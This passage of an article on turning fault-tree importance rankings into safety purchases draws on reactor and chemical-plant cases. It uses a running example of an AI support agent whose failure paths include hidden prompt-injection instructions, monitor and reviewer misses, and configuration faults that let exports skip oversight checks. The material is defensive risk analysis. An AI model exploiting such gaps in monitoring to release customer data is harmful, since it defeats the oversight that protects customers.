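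Straub and colleagues give the example of choosing among three systems that protect against an extreme load, such as a flood. System 1 costs 13 million euros and leaves an expected loss of 5.3 million. System 2 costs 15 million and leaves 0.8 million, and System 3 costs 17 million and leaves 0.1 million. System 2 has the lowest total of cost and expected loss, although System 3 is safer. The strength of System 1 has a large effect on the losses, but only if someone buys that system, so an analyst can't say how much an uncertain input matters without knowing which options are being considered. Straub and colleagues also note that nobody can reduce some of the uncertainty, such as the size of the next flood, so there is often no point in calculating what it would be worth to know it.

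For the support agent, the ranking by value of information differs sharply from the ranking by FV. If the tree's values are means and each input has an independent lognormal error with an error factor of 3, learning any one of M, R or C exactly would be worth about 0.00014, or $700 a year. Learning E would be worth about $50 a year and learning I almost nothing. Hidden instructions have an FV of 0.55, but the company would buy the same safeguards whatever it learned about them. The value for C is lower than in the two-value example because a smooth distribution makes it less likely that C is far below 0.005.

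Another round of expert elicitation would hardly be worth its cost here. Five experts at $300 an hour would cost $3,000 for two hours, and some of that time would go to inputs that can't affect the purchase. An engineer could instead search the export records for exports without a monitor verdict, which would show how much of the time the checks were off. The search might take only a day, though it would not settle the value of C because a few faults are a small sample. The company could immediately repair any fault that the search showed was still present.

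The company should also ask whether it can raise a fourth unit of money. With 4 units, the audit and the monitor together are the best purchase unless C exceeds about 0.16, so the doubt about C hardly matters. The extra unit would lower the risk by 0.0019, three times as much as perfect knowledge of C would in the two-value example.

### When there is a limit on acceptable risk

Sometimes the decision is whether to use a system at all. Borgonovo and Cillo (2017), in *Deciding with Thresholds*, combine value of information with RAW and risk reduction worth for decisions of this kind. Their measure, called decision worth, compares the top event's probability Q with the highest acceptable value, L. For a basic event with probability p, one can write it as:

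min(Q, L) − [p × min(Q₁, L) + (1 − p) × min(Q₀, L)]

Q₁ and Q₀ are again the probabilities of the top event when the basic event is certain and when it is impossible. An analyst who already has the importance scores can calculate decision worth without running the model again.

Suppose the company will use the agent only if the yearly chance of a serious release is at most 0.005. The current chance, 0.0131, is too high. M and R have a small positive decision worth, because perfecting either check would reduce the risk to 0.0044. The other three events have a decision worth of zero, because eliminating any one of them would still leave the risk above the limit. If the limit were 0.004, all five would have a decision worth of zero, because no single repair would be enough. The three safeguards together would still meet that limit, since they reduce the risk to 0.0035.

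Borgonovo and Cillo applied the measure to the coolant-leak model of the Advanced Test Reactor. With a limit somewhat below the calculated risk, only the failure of the third pump had any decision worth, and the pump would have had to become perfectly reliable to make the design acceptable. With a limit at a tenth of the calculated risk, at least ten events needed improvement. FV would have given many of these events a positive score, but the scores would not have shown that improving any one event alone could not change the decision.

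The measure is useful mainly for yes-or-no decisions. For finding the largest possible improvement in an existing plant, Borgonovo and Cillo themselves recommend risk reduction worth, which gives the same order as FV. The measure also gives the value of learning whether a failure will happen, not how probable it is. The support agent's company can learn more about the monitor's miss rate, but it cannot find out in advance whether the monitor will miss the next attempt.

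Another formula in the same paper, (L − Q₀) / (Q₁ − Q₀), is more practical for that purpose. It gives the probability of a basic event at which the decision changes. With a limit L of 0.01, the agent becomes acceptable if the monitor misses no more than 6.4 percent of attempts, or if the chance of a configuration fault is no higher than 0.28 percent. Testers can check the monitor's miss rate with planted attempts.

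Borgonovo, Cillo and Smith (2018), in *On the Relationship between Safety and Decision Significance*, point out that analysts use the same importance measures before and after a system is built, but beforehand they also need to know whether a component could change the decision to accept the design. A company that has not yet deployed its agent is in the same position.

### The airlock and the cooling system

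Safety engineers often use a ranking one step at a time. They find the component with the greatest effect on the risk, choose a measure to improve it, recalculate the ranking and repeat until the budget is spent or the risk is acceptable. *Portfolio optimization of safety measures for reducing risks in nuclear systems* (Mancuso, Compare and colleagues, 2017) compared this procedure with choosing the whole set of measures at once, using the airlock of a Canadian-designed CANDU reactor as its example. The airlock keeps the pressure around the reactor low so that contaminated air does not escape. Choosing the whole set at once left "considerably lower residual risk" at different levels of spending.

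The slides *Bayesian approach for safety barrier portfolio optimization* (2017), on the same case, list problems with the stepwise procedure. A valve comes first in the ranking, but it can be improved in two ways, and the ranking gives no basis for choosing between them. Next comes a tank, whose only improvement is very expensive, so several cheap measures elsewhere might reduce risk more. Later the valve comes up again, and a second measure might have a different effect combined with the first than it would alone.

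The options for the valve, which fails with a probability of 1 in 10,000, show how hard the last question is:

| Measure | Cost | Valve failures remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration test | 30 | 1 in 10 |
| Sensor | 40 | 1 in 100 |
| Both | 60 | 1 in 10,000 |

Buying the sensor and the test together costs less than buying them separately, and their combined effect is ten times stronger than multiplying their separate effects would suggest. But the sensor alone removes 99 percent of the valve's failures. The test would add 20 to the cost and could remove at most the remaining 1 percent, so the money would probably do more good elsewhere.

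This is good evidence that a ranking can lead to a poor set of purchases. The size of the difference is less certain, because the result of the stepwise procedure depends on several choices left to the experts. Mancuso and colleagues acknowledge that these judgements strongly affect the later steps. An expert who compared costs sensibly at each step might have come closer to the best set.

Ranking worked better in another case. In a bachelor's thesis at Aalto University, *Optimal Risk Reduction Portfolios in Fault Tree Analysis*, Losoi (2013) calculated the best way to duplicate components in a reactor's cooling system with 31 components and 147 minimal cut sets. The best order roughly matched the FV order. Duplicating one component cut the system's failure probability to 47 percent of its original value, duplicating six cut it to 9 percent, and duplicating all 31 would have cut it only to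 7 percent.

The two results are compatible. Losoi had no cost data, so he gave every component the same cost. He also assumed that each improvement meant adding a duplicate component, and that a tenth of the original's failures would disable the duplicate too. These assumptions remove most of the differences in cost and effectiveness that FV ignores. FV order is therefore a reasonable guide when the options cost about the same and work about equally well. Software upgrades, audits and human reviewers usually differ in cost or effectiveness.

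Limited evidence from outside accident prevention supports the same conclusion. *Selection of projects primary and secondary mitigation actions through optimization methods* (2023) re-examined a nuclear decommissioning project in Italy and found that an optimised choice of measures would have reduced delays and better balanced costs against risks. The study covers only one project and was done after that project had ended.

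### Purchases that belong in every portfolio

Portfolio optimisation also depends on uncertain probabilities. In *Selection of risk reduction portfolios under interval-valued probabilities*, Toppila and Salo (2017) note that the best portfolio can be sensitive to these probabilities. They develop a model that accepts a range for each probability, to find the portfolios that remain defensible across those ranges.

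One portfolio dominates another if it leaves no more risk for any combination of probabilities within the ranges, and less risk for at least one. The analyst discards every dominated portfolio and counts how often each safeguard appears in those that remain. The share is called the core index:

- A safeguard with a core index of 1 appears in every remaining portfolio, so the company can buy it without resolving the uncertainty.
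- A safeguard with a core index of 0 appears in none, so the company can reject it.
- A safeguard with a value in between needs more data or further discussion.

If each input could be up to three times lower or higher than its estimate, the support agent's company has two portfolios that no other affordable portfolio dominates with a budget of 4: the audit with the monitor, and the audit with the screening. Both include the audit, so the company can order it immediately and then decide between the monitor and the screening. With a budget of 3, the choice is between the monitor alone and the audit with the screening. These portfolios share no safeguard, so the method cannot settle any part of the purchase.

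Losoi tried a simplified version on the cooling system, with money to duplicate 10 of the 31 components. He drew probabilities at random from their ranges 4,000 times and found the best portfolio for each draw. This produced 97 different portfolios, and the most common one was best in only 18 percent of the draws. The portfolios differed mainly in 14 components, since 4 others appeared in all 97 and the remaining 13 appeared in none or almost none. The 4 that always appeared ranked first, second, third and sixth by FV, so the components ranked fourth and fifth were less certain choices than the one ranked sixth. The method is approximate, because random draws can miss a defensible portfolio.

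The core index can also help when a company has more than one aim. In *Portfolio optimization of safety measures for the prevention of time-dependent accident scenarios* (2019), Mancuso, Compare and colleagues studied a vapour cloud that ignited at a factory in Illinois in 2006 and killed one person. They looked for measures that would limit the expected harm at each stage of the accident. With a budget of 600,000 euros, three portfolios remained out of more than 260,000 possible combinations of 18 measures. The three differed only in the measures for two of the seven components, a valve and the alarm.

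The calculation took about a minute on a laptop, but the analyst must first list every measure, its cost and its effect on each failure. Mancuso and colleagues admit that this can be difficult. It may be the hardest part for an AI agent, because suppliers seldom know how much a filter will reduce successful attacks at a particular company.

### Top Event Prevention Analysis

A budget based on the ranking can also cover several failures and still leave a pathway untouched. According to Borgonovo and Cillo, the engineer Robert Youngblood made this point when he introduced Top Event Prevention Analysis, which some nuclear plants chose over importance measures. The method identifies success paths, or path sets, which are sets of failures whose prevention would rule out the top event. For the support agent, these are I with E, C with M, and C with R.

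M and R, the two events with the highest FV, do not form a path set, because exports could still skip both checks. Even preventing the top three events (M, R and I) would leave the pathway E-C open, with a probability of 0.002.

The method is to choose a path set and strongly protect every event in it. The cheapest path set that the three safeguards cover is C with M, at a cost of 4, which is also the best purchase at that budget. The audit and the screening do not cover a path set. They leave the pathway E-M-R unchanged at 0.004, more than half of the remaining risk.

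A stricter version requires at least two protected events in every pathway. Here, the company would have to protect I, E, C and one of the two checks, and could then hold the other check to a lower standard.

The path sets depend only on the structure of the tree, so errors in the experts' probabilities cannot change them. But the method treats an event as either prevented or not, while the available safeguards only make failures rarer. It works best for checking safeguards that the company has already chosen to buy on other grounds, to show which pathways would have no new protection.

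### A procedure and a record

A company with a small fault tree could go from the ranking to a purchase in these steps:

1. Use FV to find the failures worth addressing, and multiply each absolute reduction by the cost of a release to set the most that a repair could be worth.
2. List the safeguards on offer for those failures, with their full cost, the new probability each would achieve and any overlap between them. Include the time that people will spend on false alarms.
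3. Recalculate the tree for every combination the company can afford.
4. Find the value of each input at which the best combination changes. Repeat the calculation with the monitor and the reviewer missing the same attempts, and with attackers who respond.
5. Buy the safeguards that appear in every defensible combination.
6. For the rest, check the inputs that could reverse the choice, if the check costs less than the information is worth. Otherwise buy the best combination on current estimates.
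7. List the pathways that the purchase leaves untouched, and decide whether to accept them.
8. Test the safeguards after installation, and repeat the calculation whenever the agent, the monitor or the permissions change.

The company should write down enough for someone else to repeat the decision and find out later whether it was right:

| What to record | Example for the support agent |
|---|---|
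| Top event and system boundary | At least 1,000 customers' records released within a year; theft directly from the database excluded |
| Versions | Agent model, monitor and settings in use when the estimates were made |
| Each probability, with its range and source | C = 0.01, range 0.003 to 0.03, from five experts and no tests |
| Options considered, including those rejected | Monitor for 3, audit for 1, screening for 2 |
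| Findings that would reverse the choice | C below 0.005, or the reviewer approving over 40 percent of the monitor's misses |
| Predictions to check | The configuration fault is present 0.1 percent of the time after the audit |
| Counts from then on | Exports, planted attempts, misses by each check, hours with the checks off |

The record should include the experts' reasons as well as their numbers. If the estimate for C assumed that engineers change the settings once a month, and they now change them every day, readers of the record will know that the estimate is out of date. The counts should include ordinary exports as well as failures, because the company needs both to calculate a failure rate for its next tree.
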